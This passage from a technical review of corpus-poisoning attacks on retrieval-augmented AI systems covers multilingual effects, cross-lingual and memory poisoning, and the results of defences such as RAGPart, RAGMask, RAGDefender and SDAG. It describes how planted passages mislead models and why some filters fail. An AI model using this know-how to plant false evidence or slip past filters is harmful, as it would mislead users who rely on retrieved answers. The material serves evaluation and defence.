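The main measure is consistency, the share of language pairs in which the system gives the same answer about a territory. For Command-R, a model trained for RAG, consistency was 64.2% without retrieval, 74.3% with documents in the query's language, and 78.7% with documents in all relevant languages. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 79.9% without retrieval to 77.2% with documents only in the query's language. Documents from several languages seem to help because speakers of different languages then receive more of the same evidence.

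This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it could mislead someone testing for poisoning. If one planted passage made the system give the attacker's answer in every language, consistency would be perfect. In a poisoning test, consistency can show how far an attack spreads, but only alongside the attack success rate.

The fifth mode most closely resembles an attack. When the documents were in a language other than the query's, the usual bias towards the side associated with the user's language reversed. The models can evidently take a position from text in a language the user didn't use. Retrieval also changed Command-R's answers more than those of a Llama model not trained for RAG, and Li, Luo and colleagues warn that biased or false documents could harm Command-R more.

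Two of their case studies suggest how poisoned English text might affect answers. For the Spratly Islands, searches restricted to English returned the same neutral document for queries in every language tested. Given that document, GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in Vietnamese and "PRC" in Chinese. A single English passage could therefore be retrieved for queries in many languages but affect the answers differently in each. For Crimea, GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia without retrieval and Ukraine with it, in line with most of the retrieved documents.

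BordIRLines has no planted passages, and its questions often have no agreed correct answer. It also compares few languages on any one question, because *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), which supplied the queries, gives an average of 2.11 languages per territory. A difference between Swahili and Korean results may therefore come from the disputes covered rather than the languages. GPT-4o labelled most of the documents. Its judgments of relevance mostly agreed with those of human annotators, but its judgments of which side a document supports did not, which makes them a poor basis for choosing evidence for or against an attack.

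### What counts as a language preference

A reranker can add a language bias after retrieval. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour English and the query's language. With one common reranker, those two languages accounted for about 60% of the documents. That share alone does not prove bias, because English Wikipedia may contain more of the answers.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) raises this objection, proposing that the gains from translating queries into English may come from where the evidence is, and not necessarily from models preferring English. In a private corpus where most genuine documents are in Spanish, English poisoned text may still have an edge if models prefer English, but that edge could disappear if the apparent preference comes from the evidence in Wikipedia.

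The cleanest way to test whether a model prefers certain languages is to keep the content the same across them. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) starts with an English query and its relevant documents, translates the documents into other languages, and records which versions a model cites. All the models tested tended to cite the English versions for English queries, and they generally favoured documents in the query's language. Differences in the evidence can't easily explain that result, though poor translations might explain part of it.

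Even so, a model that prefers to cite documents in one language may not believe them over conflicting documents in another. If two documents are translations of the same timetable, the model can cite either without changing its answer. A poisoning test has to pair a false Spanish notice with a true English timetable, and then swap the languages. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) includes documents in several languages that give different answers, but the model is prompted to list every answer it thinks is correct, while the town's visitors want one opening time.

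Other measures of language preference are less suited to a poisoning test. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) has a model answer the same query in eight languages from the same documents, then scores each language by how similar its answer is to the other seven. A language could score well regardless of which documents the model relied on.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) studies conflicts between a model's own knowledge and evidence in several languages. It finds that the query's language and the source's language both affect whether the model follows its own knowledge or the evidence. A tester who changes both languages at once, say by comparing English queries and English poisoned text with Spanish queries and Spanish poisoned text, can't tell which change caused a difference in the results.

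A model may also repeat a false claim in the wrong language. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model Aya answered 70.4% of English questions correctly when it had an English passage, and 32.7% when the passage was in another language. It answered a further 30.8% correctly, but not in English. A poisoning test that checks only for "cerrada" will miss the attack if the system replies "closed", so each target answer needs an accepted form in every language in the test.

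### Translating the query or the documents

A pipeline can avoid some of these problems by translating. Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026) compared three designs, without an attacker, in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*. The first translates the query into English and searches only English Wikipedia. The second searches Wikipedia in many languages with the original query. The third does the same search, then translates the retrieved documents into English before the model reads them.

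The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on two multilingual question sets, using Google Translate.

| Design | MKQA | MLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the query, search English | 41.4% | 44.5% |
| Search many languages directly | 53.1% | 50.6% |
| Search many languages, then translate the documents | 57.2% | 53.6% |

Translation errors don't explain the whole gap between the first two rows, because the designs also search different corpora. Switching to GPT-4o, a better translator, improved query translation by less than two points.

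If the town translates every query into English and searches only English pages, Spanish and Polish notices can't reach the model. The genuine Spanish forum post is also excluded, however, and the attacker can switch to writing in English. Translation can introduce errors too. Residents may call the pool "la piscina de la Ribera", and a literal translation might miss the council timetable but still match a false notice that uses the nickname.

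Compared with searching only the query's language, direct multilingual search raised accuracy by about four points for well-resourced languages and by seven or eight for low-resource ones, which have fewer documents to search. Speakers of low-resource languages therefore depend more on documents in other languages, and are probably more exposed to poisoned text in them.

Ranaldi and colleagues found that translating the documents made the system less sensitive to their order. Without translation, moving the English documents to the start or end of the prompt changed the results, most clearly for Llama. This is another reason to keep the poisoned text in the same position when comparing languages. After translation, every passage reads as English from the same translator, so the system has no reason to trust one over another because of its language. Translation may also remove clumsy wording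 that could reveal poisoned text, so a filter that looks for it should run on the original as well as the translation.

### Attack tests outside English

Direct tests of poison in one language against queries in another seem to be scarce. The closest results each cover part of the problem.

#### Seven attacks on mMARCO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, mainly study what happens when several attackers target the same query. To check whether their findings depend on English, they ran seven attacks on mMARCO, the machine-translated version of MS MARCO. The attacks poison the corpus itself, with five planted passages per query and k = 5.

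The paper concludes that language does not affect its findings. The overall pattern holds, but the results for individual attacks change more. The table compares answer attack success rates on mMARCO with those from a separate scoring check on the English MS MARCO, when each attacker acts alone.

| Attack | English MS MARCO | mMARCO |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 79% | 88% |
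| GASLITE, which tunes passages to rank highly | 78% | 83% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 66% | 75% |
| AdvDecoding, which writes readable passages | 56% | 67% |
| CorpusPoison, which adds unnatural text to a false claim | 49% | 23% |
| ContentPoison, which also uses unnatural text | 15% | 18% |
| GARAG | 5% | 0.4% |

CorpusPoison's success rate fell by more than half, and retrieval is unlikely to be the reason. Its F1 score on mMARCO was 0.91. With five passages planted and five retrieved, this means that about 4.5 of the retrieved passages were planted, on average. The model received these passages but usually didn't give the target answer. The drop could come from the language, the translation, or differences between the two experiments.

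The mMARCO results give one figure per attack, pooled across languages, so good results in one language could hide poor ones in another. These figures can't show whether retrievers and models work equally well in every language, though Chen and colleagues argue that modern ones are inherently multilingual. The check also doesn't compare poisoned text in the query's language with poisoned text in English or a third language, so it leaves the mixed-corpus settings untested.

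#### Attackers trained on English

An attacker may not need much skill in the target language. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence. It reports that a language model trained on 6,000 poisoned passages, using only English inputs, could then attack in other languages. This bears on how hard it is to produce poisoned text in a language such as Polish, which is a separate question from whether a Polish passage can change the answer to a Spanish query.

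#### Poisoned memories in 20 languages

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. The attacker controls a document or web page that the assistant reads, and uses it to try to plant a false memory that will affect later conversations. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time.

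The multilingual test has 200 samples across 20 languages other than English, but its attack templates are still in English. It therefore measures how well English attack text works inside non-English material, and doesn't cover attacks written in the user's language. If the samples are evenly spread, each language has only ten, so even if all ten attacks in a language succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as about 70%.

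Here the user gives the assistant the malicious document, so, unlike in corpus poisoning, the document doesn't have to outrank genuine passages to reach the model. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) shows that a hidden trigger planted in a model's training data in one language can work in others. That attack also differs from corpus poisoning, because it requires access to the training process.

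#### Private data in five query languages

The most carefully reported language comparison is a privacy audit, *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026). The attacker writes queries that try to extract private details from 100 invented English documents. The audit doesn't measure corpus poisoning either, because the attacker adds nothing to the corpus.

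The system had two defences. A language model judged each query before the search, and a filter checked the output for emails, phone numbers and identity numbers. The table covers the 40 documents with names or addresses, which the output filter wasn't designed to catch. A document counts as leaked if any of three versions of the query extracted the detail. The last column covers the queries for all 100 documents.

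| Query language | Leaked with the output filter only | Leaked with both defences | Queries the judge blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| German | 77.5% | 0% | 96.0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 7.5% | 96.3% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 0% | 97.7% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 17.5% | 76.7% |

Swahili queries were the least effective before the judge was added and the most effective afterwards. Someone who tested the attack in every language but the defence only in English would have missed this reversal.

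The uncertainty is large, though. With only the output filter, English and Swahili were the only pair whose ranges separated clearly. With both defences, the ranges for Arabic and Swahili overlapped. The same Qwen model also translated the queries, judged them and wrote the answers, so its weakness in Swahili could have affected all three steps. When the researchers replaced the judge with a model from another family, Mistral, it blocked 1,498 of 1,500 queries. But the test contained no harmless queries, so this result does not show whether the judge would let them through.

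#### Chinese and bilingual tests

Chinese or bilingual security tests such as SafeRAG and RAG2RAG extend coverage beyond English. Running the same attack entirely in Chinese and entirely in English tests only the setting where the query and the poisoned text share a language. To measure robustness on a mixed-language corpus, a bilingual test must also include poisoned text in the language the query doesn't use.

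### Defences that depend on language

Many defences contain a component trained or tuned on English, often without mentioning it in their name. A perplexity filter is the clearest case. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)), for i = 1 to N

The filter discards passages with high perplexity because some attacks produce unnatural text. Both *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) and Chen and colleagues compute perplexity with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained mainly on English. GPT-2 may give ordinary Polish a perplexity as high as that of a scrambled English attack. In scripts such as Thai, perplexity could instead be too low, because GPT-2 breaks most characters into several pieces, and the opening pieces are easy to predict because they are nearly the same for every Thai character.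 A similar problem arises within English, since Thornton notes that a perplexity-based defence had limited success on technical text.

To check the filter, an evaluator can score a few hundred clean passages in each language. Suppose a threshold chosen on English rejects 5% of clean English passages and 60% of clean Polish ones. The filter will block most Polish poison, but only because it blocks most Polish text. For a fairer comparison, the evaluator can set a separate threshold for each language, so that the filter rejects 5% of clean passages in each, and then report how much poison it catches in each language.

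| Defence | How language can break it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Ordinary text in another language looks unusual, or unusual text looks ordinary | Clean passages rejected in each language, then poison caught at an equal rejection rate |
| Paraphraser, which rewords the query or the passages | It switches to English, drops a name or changes the meaning | Whether speakers find the same meaning, and whether clean queries still retrieve the same evidence |
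| Word-overlap filter | Poison in another language shares almost no words with the query | Overlap for genuine and planted passages in every language pair |
| Entailment model, which decides whether one text supports or contradicts another | It misses contradictions between languages | Known agreeing and contradicting pairs, within and across languages |
| Filter for similar passages | Translations of a genuine page look like copies, while varied languages hide the attacker's copies | Similarity among translations, and among poisoned passages in one language and in several |
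| Voting over separate answers | "Closed" and "cerrada" count as different answers | Vote totals before and after the answers are put into one language |

Word-overlap filters fail to catch poisoned text when the query and the passage are in different languages. Sung and colleagues' filter rejects passages that contain nearly all of a query's words, so it will never reject an English notice about the Riverside pool for a Spanish query. It won't reject genuine English pages either, so its performance on clean data may look excellent. When the query and passage share a language, the overlap count still depends on how the filter splits text into words. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, and Polish nouns change their endings, so a filter that compares exact strings may count overlap very differently from one language to the next.

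To test an entailment model across languages, the evaluator needs sentence pairs whose relation is known. For example, "The pool opens at 8 a.m. on Sundays" contradicts "La piscina está cerrada los domingos" and agrees with "La piscina abre los domingos a las ocho de la mañana". A few dozen such pairs for each combination of languages will show whether the model labels sentences "unrelated" whenever their languages differ. A defence built on a model that does this would miss contradictions between texts in different languages.

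Translating everything into English before the defence runs doesn't always fix the problem. In the privacy audit, translating Swahili queries back into English before judging them lowered the share blocked from 76.7% to 71.3%. The queries had been machine-translated from English, so some of the original meaning may already have been lost.

### Translated and native test data

A poisoning test needs both translated and native text for its questions and its attacks, because translated text makes languages easier to compare and native text is closer to how people write.

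The privacy audit shows how translation can damage an attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang treated translations under 30 characters as a sign that the translator had dropped part of the request. Between 43% and 67% of the direct requests were that short in Chinese, German and Swahili. The translator also kept the name of the target project or case intact in only 70% to 73% of queries, and an attack that has lost its target is weaker for reasons unrelated to the defence. The length check is not equally reliable across languages, because 30 characters can hold a full sentence in Chinese but rarely do in German.

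The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to machine-translated attacks and suggest collecting about 200 queries from native speakers. Attackers who are native speakers may also use idioms, local names or spelling habits that translation from English would not produce.

Poisoned passages need the same care. If residents wrote the genuine Spanish pages and the poisoned ones are machine-translated, a filter may learn to detect translation. It would then look effective in testing but miss a false notice written in natural Spanish. The reverse can happen in mMARCO, where the genuine passages are machine translations and a naturally written poisoned passage may stand out.

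Matching each false notice with a true one, as in the *CodePoisonRAG* control, helps here too if the same translator or native speaker writes both. If the filter removes as many true notices as false ones, it is reacting to how the text was produced.

An evaluator can use translation for the full test and native writing for a sample, as follows.

1. Choose the queries and false claims in one language, and translate the queries, genuine passages and poison with the same system.
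2. Have a speaker of each language check that names, numbers and negations survived. Changing "not open" to "open" reverses the attack. *Not All Languages are Equal* used a similar review, in which annotators confirmed that each document still answered its question and contained no conflicting information.
3. Give native speakers the false claim and a target length for a sample of queries, but not the translated passage. Have them write their own version.
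4. Run both versions with the same queries and corpus. Compare how often each reaches the top k, how often it changes the answer, and how often the defence removes it.

If the native passages succeed much more often than the translated ones, the translated test understates the risk. If the success rates are similar, the evaluator has some reason to trust the larger translated set in that language, but not in others.

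### Choosing the languages

A short list of languages chosen for meaningful comparison is more useful than a long list. Li, Fan and Zhuang chose Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili to cover different scripts, levels of resources and distances from English. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but each language differs from English in several ways at once, so we can't tell from their Swahili result whether the cause was scarce training data, grammar or the translator.

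**Script** affects how software splits words, perplexity scores and whether names match. Serbian is a useful test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so an evaluator can convert a passage from one to the other and change almost nothing else.

A language's **resources** affect the retriever, the model's memory and the amount of genuine evidence, and no single figure measures all three. A model can handle a language badly even if that language has a large Wikipedia. Llama 3, for example, officially supports only eight languages. The best guide is performance in the pipeline being tested, measured by retrieval accuracy without poisoned text and by how many questions the model answers correctly without documents.

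How closely two languages are related affects whether poisoned text in one can be retrieved for a query in the other. Portuguese shares many words with Spanish, so a poisoned Portuguese notice could rank well for a Spanish query even with BM25. Polish shares far fewer words with Spanish. Testing both Portuguese and Polish as the third language would show whether cross-language retrieval depends on shared words or on matching by meaning.

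The choice of languages should start with the operator's own situation, which includes the languages users read and the usually larger set that attackers can write. For the town, Spanish matters because residents ask questions in it, and Polish matters because outsiders can post in it, even if nobody asks a question in Polish.

A small test might therefore use English as the baseline, the users' main language other than English, one low-resource language, and another language that appears only in the poisoned text. At least one should be a language that the defence's designers did not use to set its thresholds.

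## Choosing attacks and defences to compare

A defence that stops one attack almost completely may barely affect another. Chen and colleagues ran several attacks separately on 100 Natural Questions queries, with five planted passages per query, then repeated the runs with three defences. The table gives answer attack success rates for the language model LLaMA-3-8B.

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
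|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 84% | 90% | 77% | 34% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access | 74% | 87% | 76% | 5% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 56% | 67% | 5% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 47% | 43% | 20% |

GASLITE still succeeds against TrustRAG on 80% of queries, though a test using only the black-box version of PoisonedRAG would suggest that the problem is nearly solved. AdvDecoding succeeds more often with RobustRAG than without it, probably because almost all of the five retrieved passages are planted, so the vote is between poisoned passages.

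Researchers have published dozens of attacks, and a test with ten similar ones can still miss a serious weakness. A smaller set works better if each attack violates an assumption behind a defence.

### Four classes of attack

| Class | Access the attacker needs | Passages per query | Kind of text | Defence assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural optimised text | The parameters of the retriever | One to five | Strings that no person would write | Odd text gives the attack away, whichever retriever it targets |
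| Text repeating the query | The likely wording of queries | One to five | Ordinary words, many of them from the query | Text that reads normally is genuine |
| A fluent false claim | The subject of the query | One | A readable statement with the wrong answer | Poison is off the subject, or comes in groups |
| Several coordinated passages | The subject, and the ability to post repeatedly | About five | Readable passages that support one false answer | Genuine passages outnumber poisoned ones |

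Real attacks can mix these classes, so a report should state the access, number of passages and kind of text for each attack.

A test can easily give the attacker too much information by revealing a query's exact wording rather than only its subject. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten rewordings of each query, built the attacks with five of them and tested on the other five. The success rate of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever hardly fell, remaining at 73%, while CorpusPoison's fell from 41% to 33%.

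Computing time also limits the choice. On one consumer graphics card, PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever took about four and a half minutes per query. Another attack, ContentPoison, took 82 minutes per query, so Chen and colleagues ran it on only 20 queries.

### RAGPart, step by step

RAGPart and RAGMask, two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed in December 2025, show how much a result depends on the attacks chosen. Both address an attacker who adds text to an irrelevant document to make it rank for a query. On the town's forum, the document might be an advertisement for a private gym, with words added to bring it up when residents ask about the Riverside pool.

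RAGPart works as follows:

1. Split every document in the corpus into N fragments.
2. Use the retriever to turn each fragment into its own vector.
3. Take every combination of k fragments and average their vectors. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document gets ten averages.
4. Search the corpus once for each combination, and keep the top p documents from each search.
5. Count how often each document appears across the searches, and pass on the p documents that appear most often.

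This relies on dense retrievers giving a fragment a vector close to the whole document's. Contriever's training encourages this because it treats a random part of a document as equivalent to the whole. A genuine page about the pool should therefore keep its place in most searches. The gym advertisement's extra words may appear in only one or two fragments, so averaging dilutes their effect.

The RAGPart defence has to average the fragments after the retriever has encoded them. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried joining the text of three fragments before encoding it. On FiQA with Contriever, one optimised attack had a success rate of 76% against this simpler method, compared with 95% without a defence and at most 1% against RAGPart.

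### The majority condition

Pathmanathan and colleagues give a condition under which the vote keeps a poisoned document out. Suppose n of its N fragments contain poison, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. They count a combination as poisoned only if it includes at least two poisoned fragments. The number of poisoned combinations is then

x = C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1)

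and the condition is

x < C(N, k) / 2

With N = 5, k = 3 and two poisoned fragments, the ten combinations divide like this:

| Poisoned fragments in the combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| None | C(3, 3) = 1 |
| One | 2 × C(3, 2) = 6 |
| Two | C(3, 1) = 3 |

So x = 3, which is less than 5, and the condition holds. In the worst case the analysis considers, the advertisement takes the last place in three searches and the genuine page it displaces keeps that place in the other seven, so the genuine page wins the vote seven to three.

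The result holds only if one poisoned fragment among three is too diluted to matter. If one is enough, nine of the ten combinations count as poisoned and the condition fails. It also fails with three poisoned fragments in total, because x rises to 7.

The analysis also assumes that all ten searches would return the same documents without an attack. In practice, the last place may go to different genuine pages in different searches. If five pages each take it in one or two searches, an advertisement that appears in three is selected. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantee for majority voting does not hold when the system selects several documents. Returning only the top document would restore the guarantee but greatly reduce search quality.

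With d poisoned documents instead of one, the limit drops from C(N, k) / 2 to C(N, k) / (d + 1). Three poisoned documents lower it to 2.5, which is already below x = 3. The common test with five planted passages per query therefore does not meet the condition, although RAGPart may still work there.

One experiment on FiQA suggests that voting protects against the attack less than averaging does. With N = 5 and k = 5, there is only one combination, the average of all the fragments, so no vote takes place. The attack succeeded on 7% of queries in that setting and 14% with k = 3, while clean performance was 60% in both.

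### RAGMask, step by step

RAGMask leaves the corpus alone and examines the passages after a first search:

1. Retrieve more passages than the model needs, for example 20 when it will receive five.
2. Hide a few consecutive tokens in a passage and measure its similarity to the query again. Repeat this along the whole passage.
3. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by a threshold δ or more, delete them. Otherwise, keep them.
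4. Rank the shortened passages again and keep the best.

Suppose the gym advertisement has a similarity of 0.80, and hiding ten tokens that echo the query lowers it to 0.45. With δ = 0.05, RAGMask deletes those tokens and the advertisement drops out of the results. But a long page of council notices may contain only one line about the pool. If hiding that line lowers the page's similarity from 0.76 to 0.62, RAGMask deletes the line as well, and residents no longer get the opening hours.

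The threshold sets the balance between these two outcomes. The next table shows results on FiQA against a fluent attack, with ten tokens hidden at a time. Clean performance here means the share of queries for which the system retrieved at least one relevant document.

| Threshold δ | Clean performance | Retrieval attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
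| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

In the last row, where δ = 0.5, the attack rate was 57% for every mask length tried, which suggests that RAGMask was deleting almost nothing. If so, something else caused the fall from 95%. A tester can check for this by running the full procedure with deletion switched off and using that run as the baseline.

RAGPart does most of its computation before any query arrives, though it has to store ten vectors per document in the example above. RAGMask runs while the user waits, and with 20 passages of 100 tokens and a ten-token mask, it has to encode 200 masked passages for each query.

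### The test on Natural Questions and FiQA

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared four attacks on four dense retrievers: Contriever, ANCE, Multilingual E5 and GTE Large. They drew 512 queries and randomly chose three irrelevant documents for each. Two attacks added unnatural optimised text, either in one place or spread through the document, and a third added the query itself. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, used a language model to rewrite the document in readable prose that would rank for the query. AdvRAGgen was trained on Contriever, but on Natural Questions it also succeeded on 70% to 81% of queries with the other three retrievers.

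RAGPart and RAGMask both greatly reduced retrieval attack success. Without a defence, it ranged from 10% to 95% across the 32 combinations of dataset, retriever and attack. It never exceeded 14% with RAGPart (N = 5, k = 3) or 9% with RAGMask.

Ordinary retrieval suffered too, as the clean results show.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
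|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 64% | 43% | 47% |

On Natural Questions, RAGPart lowers clean retrieval performance by an average of 25 percentage points and RAGMask by 13, losses the paper calls minimal. With ANCE, RAGPart finds a relevant document for only 18% of queries. A retriever that finds so few relevant documents will also find few poisoned ones, so the low attack rates there are partly a side effect of poor search. RAGMask's exact trade-off between retrieval performance and protection is uncertain because the paper lists a mask of one token for the clean results and ten tokens for the attack results.

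A weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. One of the optimised attacks succeeded on only 18% of Natural Questions queries with Multilingual E5. When Pathmanathan and colleagues ran it for longer in a smaller test, its success rate rose from 16% to 90%, so the low initial rate was poor evidence that the retriever is safe. Both defences still kept the success rate to 6% or less. The shorter run alone could not have shown whether they worked against a strong attack on E5.

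All these figures concern retrieval, since no language model answered the questions.

### Perplexity and paraphrase filters

Cheap filters make useful baselines, and the usual one rejects text with high perplexity. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2.

| Dataset and retriever | Clean text | Optimised text in one place | Optimised text spread out | Query added | AdvRAGgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
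| Natural Questions, Contriever | 143 | 989 | 1,827 | 119 | 74 |
| Natural Questions, ANCE | 143 | 5,726 | 12,021 | 119 | 74 |
| Natural Questions, Multilingual E5 | 143 | 113 | 392 | 119 | 74 |
| Natural Questions, GTE Large | 143 | 224 | 447 | 119 | 74 |
| FiQA, Contriever | 143 | 274 | 631 | 100 | 53 |
| FiQA, ANCE | 143 | 466 | 1,095 | 100 | 53 |
| FiQA, Multilingual E5 | 143 | 86 | 252 | 100 | 53 |
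| FiQA, GTE Large | 143 | 113 | 303 | 100 | 53 |

Optimised poison aimed at Contriever has a perplexity of 989 on Natural Questions, against 143 for clean text, so a perplexity filter could easily catch it. The same kind of poison aimed at Multilingual E5 has a perplexity of 113, so it looks more natural than the genuine documents. The filter's success therefore depends on the retriever under attack, even though the filter never uses the retriever. The E5 figure needs some caution because it comes from the weak version of the attack, and the paper gives no perplexity for the version that reached 90%.

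AdvRAGgen's prose scores below clean text in both datasets, and so does text that repeats the query. A filter that rejects text above a maximum score would therefore accept both kinds if it accepted an average clean document.

The clean value is 143 for both Natural Questions and FiQA, which is surprising because one uses an encyclopaedia and the other uses informal investment posts. It may be one measurement used twice, in which case the FiQA comparisons have no proper baseline. Testers should also publish the spread of scores, because averages are not enough to set a threshold. If clean documents range from 30 to 500, a filter that spares most of them would miss poisoned documents that score 224.

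The other baseline has a language model reword every document before the retriever encodes it, to break up text that exists only to raise a ranking. Pathmanathan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Rewording worked against optimised strings but failed against the added query and AdvRAGgen, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning that makes them rank highly. Rewording 2.68 million documents with a model that large also takes a lot of computation, and it changes the genuine text that users rely on.

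### Fluent false claims

The test of RAGPart and RAGMask leaves out the simplest attack on the town's help page, a short notice saying that the pool is closed on Sundays. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences cannot stop such text. They give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. A retriever should rank this document highly because it is entirely on topic, and a retriever encodes what a text is about, not whether it is true. They argue that only a defence at the generation stage can deal with it.

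That argument is convincing for a defence that compares each passage only with the query. But a filter can also compare passages with one another, or use their sources, before they reach the model. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, by Kim, Lee and Koo, presents one such filter, RAGDefender. For questions that need only one fact, it sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity and counts how many share the same prominent words to estimate how many are poisoned. It then removes that many, starting with the passages that most resemble the others.

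If the retriever returns three planted closing notices and one timetable, RAGDefender should remove the notices. It assumes that the poisoned passages are alike and that the results include at least one genuine passage. Like TrustRAG, it could also remove genuine pages that repeat one another. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack falls by no more than 2%, but that the method behaves inconsistently when the retriever returns more than ten passages.

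### Keeping passages apart inside the model

A generation-stage defence can instead limit how passages affect one another. A language model builds its representation of each token from the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention, so the representation of a passage normally depends on all earlier passages. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* introduces SDAG, which blocks attention between different passages. The question and the answer can still attend to every passage, so the model needs only one run, whereas RobustRAG needs one for each passage.

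The main experiments place the poisoned passages directly among the retrieved ones, so they measure only what happens after retrieval. The results are for 1,000 Natural Questions queries, with Llama-8B as the model, E5 as the retriever and k = 5.

| Defence | One poisoned passage: attack success | Accuracy | Two poisoned passages: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 33% | 52% | 25% |
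| RAGDefender | 33% | 28% | 19% | 35% |
| SDAG | 17% | 37% | 39% | 23% |
| Both | 17% | 31% | 16% | 31% |

SDAG performs much better than RAGDefender against one poisoned passage, but much worse against two. This fits their assumptions, since RAGDefender groups poisoned passages together, which it can't do when there is only one. If a benchmark tests only one of these settings, its choice of setting will determine which defence ranks higher.

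SDAG cuts the success rate of the single-passage attack by 24 points but raises accuracy by only four. Most of the questions on which it stopped the attack must therefore have received some other wrong answer or none.

It is also unclear why SDAG works. The paper's explanation is that poisoned passages can distort how the model processes genuine ones, and a separate analysis supports this. But in the test with a single poisoned passage, that passage comes last, so the genuine passages before it cannot attend to it even under normal attention. The gain may come from preventing the poisoned passage from attending to the genuine ones. Results were similar when the researchers moved the poisoned passage elsewhere in the prompt.

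SDAG lowers accuracy when there is no attack, although brief further training recovered the loss. It also requires control over the model's attention, so it can't be used with models available only through an online service. The experiments use English Wikipedia and short-answer questions, and do not test other languages or specialist corpora.

### When several attackers compete

A popular question may attract more than one attacker. If residents ask which swimming school is best, three schools might each post claims that they are the best. Chen and colleagues built PoisonArena to study this kind of competition. GPT-4o wrote eight plausible wrong answers to each query, and in each round between two and seven attackers promoted different ones. Each attacker planted five passages, but the retriever returned only five in total.

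With GPT-3.5 as the language model, the success rate of PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever fell from 88% when it was the only attack to 11% when it competed with others. The main experiment, which used LLaMA-3-8B, gave nearly the same result. The table shows the results of the main experiment, with the paper's retrieval scores converted into the average number of an attacker's passages among the five retrieved.

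| Attack | Success alone | Success in competition | Passages retrieved alone | Passages retrieved in competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PoisonedRAG, with access | 84% | 12% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| PoisonedRAG, without access | 74% | 8% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 4.3 | 1.4 |

PoisonedRAG declines mostly because it loses its places in the results. GASLITE's decline is harder to explain because it still holds almost all five places. The model should therefore receive nearly the same text as when GASLITE is the only attack.

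Part of the fall comes from the test's design, because the attackers want different answers and usually only one can win. If every number of attackers from two to seven is equally likely, the average round has 4.5 attackers. If exactly one attacker wins each round, seven equally strong attacks would each win 1 / 4.5, or 22%, of the rounds they entered. That makes 22% a fairer comparison for PoisonedRAG's 12% than 84%, though 12% is still low.

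Competition between attackers may not protect the person asking the question. When AdvDecoding and PoisonedRAG with access competed only with each other, they succeeded on 30% and 57% of queries. Some answers may have named both targets, so the system gave at least one false answer on 57% to 87% of queries. A test with several attackers should therefore report how often the system gives any attacker's answer, as well as each attacker's own success rate.

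Competition can also change which attack looks stronger. PoisonedRAG without access beats AdvDecoding by 74% to 49% when each acts alone, but loses by 34% to 39% when they compete. Competition is therefore also worth testing for product reviews, elections and other contested subjects. For most corpora, it is better to start with a single attacker, because each attack then faces less interference.

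### Which defences to run side by side

A useful comparison covers defences that work in different ways. A small set might contain a perplexity filter, a defence that compares each passage with the query (such as RAGMask), one that compares passages with one another (such as RAGDefender), and a generation-stage defence (such as RobustRAG or SDAG). Hybrid retrieval belongs in the set if the operator could switch to it.

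The set also needs a control that randomly deletes as many passages as the filter being tested. If one of five passages is poisoned, deleting one at random removes the poison 20% of the time. A filter should do clearly better than that before anyone credits its method.

Most defences have a setting like RAGMask's δ, which their designers may have set cautiously or aggressively. Comparing RAGMask at δ = 0.01 with a cautiously set filter would mainly show the effect of the two thresholds chosen. The tester can instead use queries separate from the test set to tune each defence until they all lose about the same amount of performance, say two percentage points, when there is no attack. The tester can then compare attack success.

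### Why the attacker must know the defence

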